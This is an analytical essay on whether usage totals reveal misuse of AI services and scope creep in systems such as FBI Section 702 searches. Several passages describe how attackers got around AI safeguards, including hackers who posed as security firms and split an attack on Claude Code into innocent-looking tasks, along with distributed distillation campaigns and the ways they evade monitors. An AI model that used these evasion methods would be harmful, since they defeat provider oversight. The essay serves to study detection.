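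Anthropic built the first tool of this kind. *Clio*, by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, presents it as a way for AI assistants to analyse and group conversations while protecting privacy. The tool supplies the data for Anthropic's Economic Index. When the index began in February 2025, Anthropic took about a million conversations from one week and kept only those about work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025).

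OpenAI launched its dashboard, Signals, a year later. Automated classifiers sort messages by topic and by whether the user is asking for information, requesting a task, or expressing a feeling or view. OpenAI publishes figures only for sufficiently large groups and adds a small amount of random noise, a technique known as differential privacy, so that nobody can use the figures to identify an individual (OpenAI, 2026).

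Microsoft has done something similar for business customers, whom the other dashboards mostly leave out. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) used samples of 15,000 conversations a day with Microsoft's office assistant, M365 Copilot, over about a week in February 2026. Researchers worked in an "eyes-off" system and could export only percentages and other aggregate figures, after a privacy review.

| Publication | What it covers | How it reports use | What it leaves out |
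|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Signals | Personal ChatGPT accounts | Shares of messages, country rankings | Business accounts, the coding agent Codex |
| Anthropic's Economic Index (2025 launch) | Claude conversations about work | Shares of conversations | Conversations not about work |
| Google's ATLAS | Gemini app, AI Mode, unpaid API | Shares and indices, plus monthly users of two products | Content of paid API use, AI in Google's other products |
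| Microsoft's study | M365 Copilot | Shares of conversations | Personal use of other Microsoft chatbots |

#### Shares without totals

Google comes closest to publishing a denominator. It reports more than 900 million monthly users for the Gemini app and more than a billion for AI Mode, but not the number of conversations. Iscenko and colleagues estimate that between 135 and 260 million people a month use the two products for work, based on the finding that 14 per cent of conversations are about work. This treats a share of conversations as a share of people. If every user had one conversation about work and six about other things, about 14 per cent of conversations would be about work, even though every user would be using the products for work.

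OpenAI has published usage totals before, including daily message counts in its 2025 study with academic economists. But the dashboard in its *Signals individual data* (2026) ranks countries by messages per person without showing the number of messages. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows weekly users in each region only relative to July 2023, so a tenfold rise could mean growth from 100,000 users to a million, or from 10 million to 100 million.

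These publications are good at showing how common purposes change over time, such as the balance between work and private use, but much worse at showing abuse. Signals leaves out people who have opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats, and anyone planning a fraud can opt out. OpenAI's analysis of how new users' habits change also leaves out banned users, who would interest anyone studying misuse.

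The privacy thresholds hide new forms of misuse when a warning would be most valuable, because new misuse begins with a few people. Google deletes any cluster with fewer than ten users in the sample, and OpenAI's 2025 study returned results only for groups of at least 100, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If a sample contains one interaction in a thousand, a new use would need about 10,000 interactions, each from a different person, before it could be expected to reach ten users in the sample. A threshold is still sensible for a public dashboard, because a description of what three people did might identify them, but a company's safety team could use a lower one internally.

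Even AI companies have incomplete data on business use of their own systems. The content of paid API requests isn't available to Google for this research, so it can only count them by country. The country may also be wrong, because Google sees the location of the server that sent the request. If a Mexican firm's chatbot runs on a server in Texas, its customers' questions count as American.

### What outsiders found

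The AI Observatory set out to check company reports against conversations from other sources. Guo reports that it combined 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025 between about 5,000 people and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Because the collection covers so many models, researchers can compare how people use different products, which no company can do from its own logs.

The project found that a filter such as the Economic Index's, which keeps only conversations about work, would remove 48 per cent of these chats. The filter suits an economist who wants to know which jobs AI is changing. But a reader who took the result for a picture of all chatbot use would miss nearly half of it, including conversations about illness and those people start because they are lonely. The filter would remove even more of Google's data, where 86 per cent of conversations are not about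 work.

Omissions can also come from the choice of categories. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent company reports didn't mention erotic or pornographic content. There is plenty of it in WildChat, a public collection of conversations that the Allen Institute for AI gathered by offering free chatbots to people who agreed, twice, to let researchers publish their chats. WildChat's users are probably more technical than most, so the collection can't show how common erotic chats are on ChatGPT or Claude, but it makes it hard to believe that the companies' users never write them. The companies may be filing such chats under a heading like writing or self-expression.

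Broad categories also hide differences between kinds of work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of American workers about the tasks they used AI for. Compared with that survey, measures from chat logs put too many conversations into generic activities that occur in many occupations. The criticism is more persuasive because David Deming, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on OpenAI's study and on Signals, so it applies to data he helped produce. This weakness would be serious for the council from earlier sections, because a dashboard that filed the housing office's eviction letters under "writing" would group them with a press release about recycling.

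In spring 2026 Anthropic let groups at Stanford and Oxford, and the evaluation organisation METR, each study about 250,000 conversations using their own questions (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers wrote questions such as "What type of guidance is this person asking for?", Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and their percentages. The contracts let Anthropic review results for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that might help people break its rules, but did not let it block findings it disliked. The Stanford group found that over half of conversations involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo, whereas earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves.

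The arrangement gave the outsiders much more freedom than a dashboard would. But Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that nobody can read the conversations to catch the mistake. The researchers therefore tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there still gave misleading results on Claude's data, because WildChat has more casual and creative chats.

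### Microsoft's keyword counts in the German elections

In 2024 Marsh and the research group AlgorithmWatch tested how chatbots answered questions about regional elections in three eastern German states. They needed to know what voters asked, so they asked Microsoft, Google and OpenAI how many prompts contained certain election terms. The part of the Digital Services Act that lets researchers demand such data was not yet fully in operation, so they had to rely on the companies' goodwill.

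Microsoft provided monthly counts for a few keywords, along with data for four-day periods around the elections. Marsh reports that the counts rose from 2,000–4,000 prompts per state in August to over 6,000 in September, the month of the elections. Data from a similar request before the 2025 federal election showed many more prompts about the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) than about any other party.

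The researchers learned from these counts that people did ask Microsoft's chatbot about elections, and that interest rose at the expected time. An increase of a few thousand prompts would not have shown up in a total for all subjects. The counts were also a reason to test questions about the AfD with particular care.

But monthly totals suited these elections badly. Saxony and Thuringia voted on 1 September 2024, so almost all of the September count for those states came after the polls closed. A question about party programmes in the last week of August counted towards the lower August figure, and one about coalition talks in mid-September towards the higher September figure. The August prompts matter more to a researcher worried that a chatbot misleads voters. Weekly or daily counts would have separated prompts sent before the vote from those sent after it, but the four-day figures did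 so only for the days closest to the vote.

The keywords were another limitation. Someone who typed the name of the AfD might have been a supporter, an opponent or a pupil doing homework, and someone who asked whom to vote for without using a listed term wasn't counted. The researchers couldn't request different keywords after seeing the first results. The prompt counts also didn't show whether use of the chatbot had grown across all subjects after the summer holidays.

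### Two reviews of the whole field

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies, reviewed what 13 organisations had published about the effects of their models. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* draws on more than 150 papers, websites and other documents, and concludes that the public has more information about AI use than ever but doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Companies report child abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. The review rates the leading organisations' progress in sharing usage information as "significant". Its web page rates the others' progress as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another, so it is hard to tell how far behind they are.

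Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, and in 2025 they added questions about usage data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score had fallen from 58 to about 40 in a year. How people use the models, and with what effect, was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

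Part of that fall may be due to changes in the index's questions and the addition of companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But scores also fell for companies included in both years. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. The scores predate Signals and ATLAS, so the index probably understates what OpenAI and Google now publish about ordinary use. There is less reason to revise its findings on abuse.

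### Why companies withhold more

Companies most often cite privacy as their reason for withholding usage data, and it is a strong reason to withhold the conversations themselves. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and employers, and removing a name doesn't always hide who wrote something. Anthropic presents its tool Clio as an answer to this problem and compares it to Google Trends. The comparison is somewhat generous, because anyone can type a term into Google Trends, while outsiders can put questions to Clio only if Anthropic selects them.

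Commercial secrecy is a more plausible reason than privacy for withholding totals. Regular totals could show rivals which products were growing, and investors would notice a bad quarter. Anthropic's contracts with outside researchers protected its confidential information as well as its users' privacy. Privacy is a poor reason because the number of active accounts in a half-year reveals nothing about any one of them, and Google publishes monthly users without apparent harm. A company worried about commercial secrecy could publish bans per million accounts, which would show whether the rate was rising without revealing the size of the business.

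Companies also worry about helping people evade their safeguards. Anthropic told its outside researchers about most of the rule-breaking in their results, but it altered or removed categories that described how users had got round its protections. This affected less than 5 per cent of categories and conversations in each study. The worry about evasion justifies withholding descriptions of methods much better than it justifies withholding percentages. The share of conversations that seek help with fraud would be of little use to a fraudster, and Anthropic's tool can already produce percentages for prohibited activities.

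Cost is also an obstacle. Anthropic found its pilot slow and expensive because every set of results needed legal and privacy review. A standard table of a few rates, calculated the same way every six months, would need far less review than a new research question each time.

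## Whether totals reveal misuse

Usage counts have some chance of revealing misuse that takes many requests, but almost none of revealing misuse that takes very few. A company that wants to copy a rival's model needs hundreds of thousands of its answers, and a fraud ring may hold thousands of conversations at once. Someone planning an attack, however, may get what they need from a few requests in one evening.

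### Copying campaigns

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese rivals of distilling Claude in breach of the company's terms. It attributes over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to them: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The figures come from a competitor that uses them to argue for export controls on chips, and outsiders don't have the logs to check them.

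Sixteen million is about 0.6 per cent of the 2.6 billion messages that ChatGPT handled in one day in mid-2025. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but if they took a month, they would have added only about 0.02 per cent to traffic on that scale. Claude's total is unpublished and probably smaller. Even if it was a tenth of ChatGPT's, the campaigns would have added about 0.2 per cent, much less than the drop in traffic on an ordinary public holiday.

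Later campaigns were larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The table compares that peak with two other campaigns in the same document and with an average ChatGPT user. The figure for the average user is 2.6 billion daily messages divided by 700 million weekly users, as given in United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

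| Source of requests | Requests | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 850 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed questions | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |
| Average ChatGPT user, mid-2025 | 2.6 billion | over 700 million | 1 | about 4 |

The Alibaba accounts were over 200 times as busy as the average ChatGPT user, which is plain in any one account's count. They would still be invisible in the total of a service as large as ChatGPT, because there were so few of them:

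share of all requests = share of accounts × how many times busier than average they are

3,500 accounts are 0.0005 per cent of 700 million. Multiplying that share by about 230 gives a little over 0.1 per cent of all requests.

A high rate doesn't prove misuse, though. In the agent session described earlier, each user message led to nine API calls. At that rate, a programmer who sends a coding agent 95 messages in a day also generates about 850 calls.

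According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if its own model had written them, and kept some of the exchanges for training. The accounts it used don't stand out even when examined individually, because each sent about as many requests as an ordinary person and real people had written the questions.

Anthropic describes a pattern across accounts in the February cases, but doesn't say which signal came first. Its example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which "may seem benign on its own". The pattern appears when variations of that prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and had coordinated timing. Part of the evidence was the volume of one narrow kind of request, which a program can count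 only by processing what users type.

Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A count of requests per model would have shown the move, but many honest customers also switch when a new model comes out.

### Espionage and fraud

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hacking campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as probing networks for weaknesses and sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

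The hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". This suggests that persistent activity exposed the hackers, rather than one alarming request or a jump in total traffic. The statement doesn't specify whether Anthropic's software flagged the number of requests, the long run of security tasks, or both.

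Anthropic's correction to its web summary of the case shows how much the request rate matters. The summary first put the AI's peak at thousands of requests per second, but a day later Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". ChatGPT was handling about 30,000 messages a second that summer. Another two thousand a second would have raised its total by nearly 7 per cent, which an operator might notice, but another three would have raised it by only 0.01 per cent. Three requests a second is far too fast for a person typing, so it would show in the count for a single account. But a software firm running a dozen coding agents, each making a call every four seconds, would reach the same rate.

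The most active attackers aren't necessarily the most dangerous. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. They gave one espionage group the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 known attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. Across all the accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27. The study counted techniques, not requests, so it doesn't show how well request counts would have identified the worst offenders, but it is still a reason not to rank suspects by how active they are.

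High volume can also look like commercial success. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on a network of dating apps. In two weeks they sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, who believed they were talking to humans. That is at most about seven messages per user per day, and an honest companion app with as many users could easily produce the same volume. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, so even someone reading single exchanges could have missed the fraud. Most of the studio's accounts belonged to networks that resell access to Claude, and Anthropic says its general measures against such networks often shut down accounts like these.

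An account-level count would probably be most useful when a criminal takes over someone else's account. In another of Anthropic's cases, an attacker used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic doesn't say who noticed. The company was well placed to notice, because it knew which of its programs should be using the key and could have investigated any calls beyond theirs.

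### How well volume-based detection works

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) is the most detailed test of these methods. Khilar hid a copying campaign in each week's traffic of real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. The campaign's 50 accounts sent about 1,640 maths problems a week in total, or about 33 each. A typical account sent as many prompts, so no single account looked unusually active.

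Tests that examined one account at a time caught the campaign in at most 1 per cent of weeks. Of the methods Khilar tried, the one closest to a plain usage count measured the busiest accounts' share of traffic. Khilar set it to give false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks, but it gave them in 14 per cent.

Methods that used the topics of the prompts did much better. Khilar tested them on 17 later weeks that were not used to design them. One method sorted prompts by topic and looked for topics with unusually high volume. It caught the campaign in 61 per cent of weeks, with false alarms in 1.5 per cent. Methods that looked for groups of accounts drifting towards the same topics caught it in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 per cent. When the campaign disguised half its prompts, the detection rate fell to 37 per cent for the topic-volume method and 57 per cent for the best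 group method.

Detection is difficult because honest users also act together. A homework deadline sends a whole class to the same problems, and a company's software sends similar prompts from several accounts. Khilar shows that this puts a ceiling on any detector. Suppose that in 10 per cent of weeks some honest group behaves exactly like a copying campaign, and that the provider tolerates false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks. A detector can't tell that group from a campaign, so it must flag both equally often. If it flagged more than a tenth of the honest groups, it would already exceed the 1 per cent limit. Therefore:

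share of campaigns caught ≤ false-alarm rate ÷ share of weeks with an honest lookalike = 1% ÷ 10% = 10%

The test was also easier than real life because the campaign made up 14 to 50 per cent of the accounts in each week. When it made up 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. Alibaba's 3,500 accounts would be 0.35 per cent of a million customers. But the test was harder in another way, because Alibaba made no attempt to match ordinary volumes. Khilar expects simple account-level limits to catch campaigns like Alibaba's, and considers relays like Moonshot's the hardest to catch.

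#### Timing without content

A provider can learn more from request records than from a total, even without processing the content. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses only the account and the times when each request arrived and its answer finished.

Suppose eight programs share 40 accounts. Each program sends a request, waits for the answer, and sends the next one from a randomly chosen account. Any one account is busy at irregular times, but the number of requests in progress never exceeds eight and stays fairly steady, because a program that finishes on one account soon starts on another. Forty unconnected people would produce a total that varied much more. Khilar measures the difference with a ratio:

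R = variance of the group's total ÷ sum of the variances of its accounts

Here the total is the number of requests in progress at a given moment, and variance measures how much a number fluctuates. For unconnected users the fluctuations are independent and R is 1. For programs that share accounts at random,

R = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/M)

where p is the share of time each program spends waiting for an answer and M is the number of accounts. If answers take three seconds and the programs pause for one second between requests, p is 0.75. With 40 accounts, R is about 0.25, so the total fluctuates only a quarter as much as it would for unconnected users.

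Khilar tested a set of such measures on three hours of records from a commercial AI platform with up to 3,069 active accounts, after adding artificial campaigns to the records. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the method took no more than 20 minutes, for several common kinds of software, to rank a randomly chosen remaining campaign account above a randomly chosen other account at least 94 per cent of the time. Without any known campaign accounts to start from, a search of the whole platform failed to find the added campaigns. An attacker who knows the method can also evade it, though in some conditions doing so slows the campaign by about 40 per cent.

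Timing is therefore most useful after another method has detected misuse. A content filter might catch ten accounts, and investigators could then use the timing of those accounts' activity to find forty more whose prompts looked innocent.

### Misuse that takes few messages

Someone who spends an evening asking a chatbot about a planned attack might send 50 messages. On a service with 2.6 billion messages a day, that is one message in 52 million. The person's own count wouldn't look odd either, because a student revising for an exam might send just as many. Breaking the total down into smaller groups, or even individual users, therefore wouldn't reveal this misuse.

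The biological cases in Anthropic's September document have the same problem. In May 2026 a program that screens content for biological risks blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research at a military institute that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. That single request led investigators to a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. In another case a researcher discussed experiments on bird flu over several weeks and thousands of messages, but a scientist who relies on Claude to analyse ordinary data could send as many. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm.

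In a third case, one account exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days because it was reselling access to more than a dozen customers. One customer used the account for about an hour to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The content filter let the work through, partly because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic traced the account's logins to a network it had already banned. A message count might lead an investigator to a reseller like this, and so indirectly to low-volume misuse, but the investigator would have to read the messages to find the grant application.

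Most detection of low-volume misuse therefore depends on content. OpenAI's referrals to the police, for example, are based on what people write. Some newer tools examine the model's internal activity instead of its text. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to detect misuse from the numbers a language model computes as it processes each token. It detected 93.1 per cent of harmful passages in a hacking test, compared with 72.7 per cent for a second language model that read the text. They set the program to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions, which is too many for anything but a first filter on a busy service. But the program can act on a single request, without waiting for a pattern to build up.

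### What finer counts cost

People who test AI models are especially likely to be wrongly suspected. In the WildChat data, Khilar also simulated honest groups of three or ten accounts working through a standard set of maths problems, as a company might do to compare models before buying one. One of the detectors that had caught copying in 86 per cent of weeks flagged these honest groups in 87 to 88 per cent of weeks.

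Timing can also wrongly implicate companies that spread their work over several accounts. Khilar calculates that if honest shared setups outnumber copying campaigns by ten to one, about nine in ten alarms based on timing alone will flag honest users. Starting from known offenders reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. In one test, Khilar took as many of the top-ranked accounts as the campaign contained, and between 29 and 72 per cent of them belonged to it, depending on the campaign's software.

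Mistakes do the most harm when a provider bans accounts automatically, because a small firm could lose the tool its business runs on. Khilar reports that in October 2026 Anthropic described classifiers that ban copying accounts, often within two hours, with a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. The number of wrongful bans depends on what that rate is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of all honest accounts, a million honest customers could suffer up to 1,000 wrongful bans, whereas if it is a percentage of bans, 24,000 bans would include at most 24 mistakes.

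Finer counts also reduce users' privacy. To link accounts, a provider needs to keep payment details, internet addresses or exact times, which can reveal when someone works and with whom. Anthropic now requires some users to prove their identity when it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans those who don't. Investigations can also expose bystanders. When Anthropic examined the questions Moonshot had forwarded, it found internal code and working passwords from an engineer who thought he was using Moonshot's own model.

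Some customers pay for a service in which the provider doesn't keep their content. Hospitals have good reasons to want this, but the platform in the mosquito-borne virus case used such a service to hide what its researchers were asking. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology requires knowing who the users are and retaining some data. If the provider deletes the content, it may have little left except counts and timing, and it can't learn anything from those about a grant application written in an hour.

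### Evidence that would settle the question

AI companies could settle much of this question by publishing how they found each confirmed case of misuse. The most useful details would be the first signal, how long the misuse had gone on by then, and how many innocent accounts the same signal had flagged. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic found its 832 accounts through automated safeguards and investigations, but they don't say how many came from each, or whether usage volume helped identify any of them. Readers could then see whether account-level counts gave days of warning or merely confirmed what a content filter had already found.

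Such a list would still omit cases that nobody found. A company could estimate their number by running two detectors separately. Suppose a volume detector finds 60 abusive accounts, a content detector finds 40, and 24 appear on both lists. The volume detector has found 24 of the content detector's 40, or 60 per cent. If it finds the same share of all abusive accounts, there are about 100 in total. The two detectors together have found 76, so about 24 remain hidden. The true number would be higher if both detectors tend to catch the same obvious offenders.

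A company could also plant artificial campaigns in its own traffic, as Khilar did with public data, and record which alarms detected them and how soon. It would know exactly how many campaigns it had planted, and it could include the small, slow ones that its existing alarms are most likely to miss.

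## Whether totals reveal scope creep

People who use a system beyond its approved purpose often don't try to hide it, because many of them don't know the purpose had limits. That should make scope creep easier to find than misuse. But the total may not change if the new use replaces the old, as with the council's chatbot.

Suppose a hospital approves an AI tool to transcribe doctors' dictated letters to patients. Managers then start using it without approval to transcribe staff meetings, while some clinics go back to typing their letters.

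| Recordings per month | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Patient letters (approved) | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Staff meetings (unapproved) | 200 | 1,200 |
| Total | 10,200 | 10,200 |
| Unapproved share | 2% | 12% |

Unapproved use has grown sixfold, but no alarm based on the total could go off, however good its baseline. The growth could go unnoticed even if the fall in letters didn't exactly offset it. If the doctors had sent 9,300 letters instead of 9,000, the total would have risen by 3 per cent, which most managers would ignore. A spending limit can also keep the total constant. If the hospital pays for 10,200 recordings a month and always uses them all, every extra meeting replaces a letter.

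Counting minutes of speech might have exposed the change. If a letter takes two minutes to dictate and a meeting lasts an hour, the tool processed 32,000 minutes in January and 90,000 in December. The operator would have seen use almost triple, though she couldn't have told whether meetings or much longer letters caused the increase. If the new purpose takes about as much time or computing as the old one, changing the unit doesn't help, and she has to split the count by purpose.

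### Delayed-notice warrants

American court statistics show how much such a split can reveal. Police normally tell people when they search their homes, but with a delayed-notice or "sneak and peek" warrant, they search first and tell the occupant later. Congress wrote this power into federal law in the Patriot Act, which it passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and which supporters presented as a defence against terrorism. Congress began requiring reports on the warrants in 2006, and the Administrative Office of the US Courts now publishes the number of requests by type of offence.

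| Year to September | All requests | Drug cases | Terrorism cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,970 | 3,034 | 37 |
| 2013 | 11,129 | 9,401 | 51 |

The total almost tripled in three years. Drug cases accounted for 89 per cent of the 7,159 additional requests, and terrorism for only 14 requests. By 2013 fewer than one request in 200 concerned terrorism. Someone who saw only the total might have concluded instead that the terrorist threat was growing, or that police were taking it more seriously.

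The labels are believable because police had little reason to disguise a drug case. The Patriot Act allowed delayed notice in investigations of any federal crime, so this use was legal, but it had drifted from the reason politicians had given for the power. Voters who had accepted that reason could see from the figures that most searches had little to do with it. The courts did the counting instead of the police, much as Google did for geofence warrants. The count would probably have been less reliable if the law had allowed these searches only for terrorism and the police had filled in the form themselves.

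### The FBI's searches for Americans

The FBI has labelled its own searches, and the rules it works under give it reasons to care about the result. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. When Americans write to or phone those foreigners, the agencies collect the Americans' side too. FBI staff can then search the bureau's portion of the data for an American's name, phone number or email address. With narrow exceptions, they need specific grounds to expect that the search will find foreign intelligence.

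FBI staff have often run searches without an adequate reason to expect foreign intelligence. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's inspector general, lists such searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020 and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

The official totals look like a story of abuse followed by reform. Each year runs from December to November.

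| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Justice Department lawyers found the improper searches by reviewing samples of FBI searches, not from the totals. They had been finding them since about 2016, and the government first published an FBI total in 2022. An earlier total would have been little help, since searches for the 19,000 donors would have made up about 2 per cent of the searches in 2020 and less than 1 per cent in 2021. The totals might show whether the reforms worked, but several other things changed at the same time.

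#### One investigation and a default setting

The peak in 2021 came largely from a single employee. In the first half of that year the FBI ran 3,171,012 searches for Americans, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog. Almost all of them came from batch jobs, in which one command runs many searches, and the employee had run several large ones to look for possible American victims of Russian hackers. The FBI's method also inflates the count. If one name in a batch of 50 belongs to an American, its systems count all 50 as searches for Americans.

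In the second half of 2021 the number fell to 223,041. Until that summer, a search across several FBI databases included the Section 702 data unless the user opted out. The FBI changed the default, and users now have to opt in. PCLOB reports that the number fell by 93 per cent after this change, but says in a footnote that the Russian investigation had inflated the earlier figure. Comparing 2020 with 2022 leaves out that investigation and still shows a fall of 86 per cent.

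Part of that fall probably came from another rule, from June 2021, which required a lawyer to approve any batch of 100 or more searches. But the default must have mattered too, because DOJ OIG describes staff who had searched the data without meaning to or realizing it. Americans gained privacy when these searches stopped, though the agents involved had not become more restrained.

#### The counting rule

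The FBI also switched from counting every search to counting each distinct search term once a year, starting with its 2022 figures. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) gives the example of an email address, which the FBI would count once no matter how many employees searched for it or how often. One American might have ten terms, such as a passport number and several email addresses, so the new figure isn't a count of people either.

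The size of this effect varies from year to year. For 2021, the two half-year figures use the old rule and add up to the often quoted 3.4 million. The new rule gives 2.96 million, which is 13 per cent less. For 2022, the old rule gave around 200,000 and the new one gives 119,383, about 40 per cent less. Comparing 3.4 million in 2021 with 119,383 in 2022 therefore mixes the two rules and shows a 28-fold fall. The fall is 17-fold under the old rule and 25-fold under the new one.

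Critics can also overstate the effect of the counting rule. The Brennan Center is a legal institute that campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance. *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, a Just Security article by authors from the center, says the number of searches dropped to 57,094 in 2023 after the change in counting. But the 2022 figure of 119,383 already uses the new rule, so the change can't explain why searches halved the following year.

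#### Restraint

Searches fell by another 90 per cent between 2023 and 2024, although neither the default setting nor the counting rule changed. The rules for searching did become stricter. In June 2023 the FBI introduced penalties for employees who repeatedly broke the rules through carelessness. From September, employees had to write a justification before searching instead of afterwards. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 then required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American in advance, except in emergencies, and the Justice Department to audit it later.

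Restraint is therefore the most likely explanation for this part of the fall, but nobody has established how much of that restraint was desirable. According to DOJ OIG, no official body had analysed the causes. Witnesses mentioned the paperwork, "audit fatigue" and a fear of "FISA jail", their colleagues' name for the penalties. None of the interviewed employees who run searches said they were reluctant themselves, though they had heard of others who were. The low number could mean that agents have stopped running useless searches, as the reforms intended, or that they have stopped looking for the victims of foreign hackers, which would be a bad result.

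Some FBI staff may also be reading through the data by hand instead of searching it. The Justice Department told PCLOB of anecdotal evidence that this was happening. It would lower the number of searches, but an agent who reads a whole file may see more of an American's messages than one who searches it for a name.

#### The rise in 2025

FBI searches of Americans' data rose by 34 per cent in 2025. The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans’ data last year* (2026) reports that the FBI's letter disclosing the increase to Congress gave no reason for it. Later official statistics split some of the searches by purpose, which gives outsiders more information.

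According to ODNI, the FBI's searches to meet its duties to preserve or hand over evidence in court cases rose from 113 to 1,081. That increase of 968 is about half the overall rise of 1,895. The true proportion may be lower, because only the court-case figure includes repeated searches. A prosecutor may have to run such a search to find evidence that helps the defendant, so growth in these searches is much less worrying than growth in searches for protesters.

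The share of searches that found anything also fell, from 38 to 28 per cent, according to The Record. Multiplying the totals by these rounded percentages gives about 2,100 successful searches in each year, so the FBI ran many more searches in 2025, but about the same number retrieved data.

Another breakdown is less reassuring. PCLOB reports that "sensitive" searches, which concern people or groups prominent in fields such as politics, the media and religion, rose from 227 to 839. Their share of all searches rose from about 4 per cent to about 11 per cent, although the two counts may treat repeated searches differently. FBI lawyers or senior officials must approve these searches, so the increase doesn't prove scope creep. But it resembles the shift in the hospital example, and an overseer who saw only that total searches had risen 34 per cent from a very low level would have missed it.

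#### The filter tool

The totals left out some searches. The FBI's main system for storing this data has a filter that lists the people who have been in contact with a foreign target. An agent who has already run one search can pick a name from the list and see that person's communications. The filter dates from 2014. The FBI treated it as a way of sorting results and kept no record of its use.

Justice Department lawyers noticed the filter in August 2024. In February 2025 they concluded that each use was itself a search, and the FBI switched the tool off. It later reactivated a version that records every use and requires the usual justification. Nobody can reconstruct the earlier uses, but when the filter picked out an American, the agent had probably not obtained the approval or written the justification that the rules required.

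PCLOB judges the risk to privacy "likely to have been minimal", because the filter almost always showed a subset of what the agent's first search had found. That is good reason to think the tool exposed few additional messages. But the rules are also meant to control when an agent singles out an American. A search for a foreign businessman might return thousands of messages, and the agent could then use the filter to gather those about one of his American customers.

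The missing searches make the decline harder to measure but don't necessarily explain it. Uses of the filter were already left out of the totals when the totals were high, so they could account for the fall only if agents used the filter more as they ran fewer ordinary searches. Agents had a reason to do so, since ordinary searches required more and more paperwork and the filter required none. The evidence that would show whether they did either no longer exists or never existed. Part of the rise in 2025 could also come from the new version of the filter, whose uses the FBI now counts.

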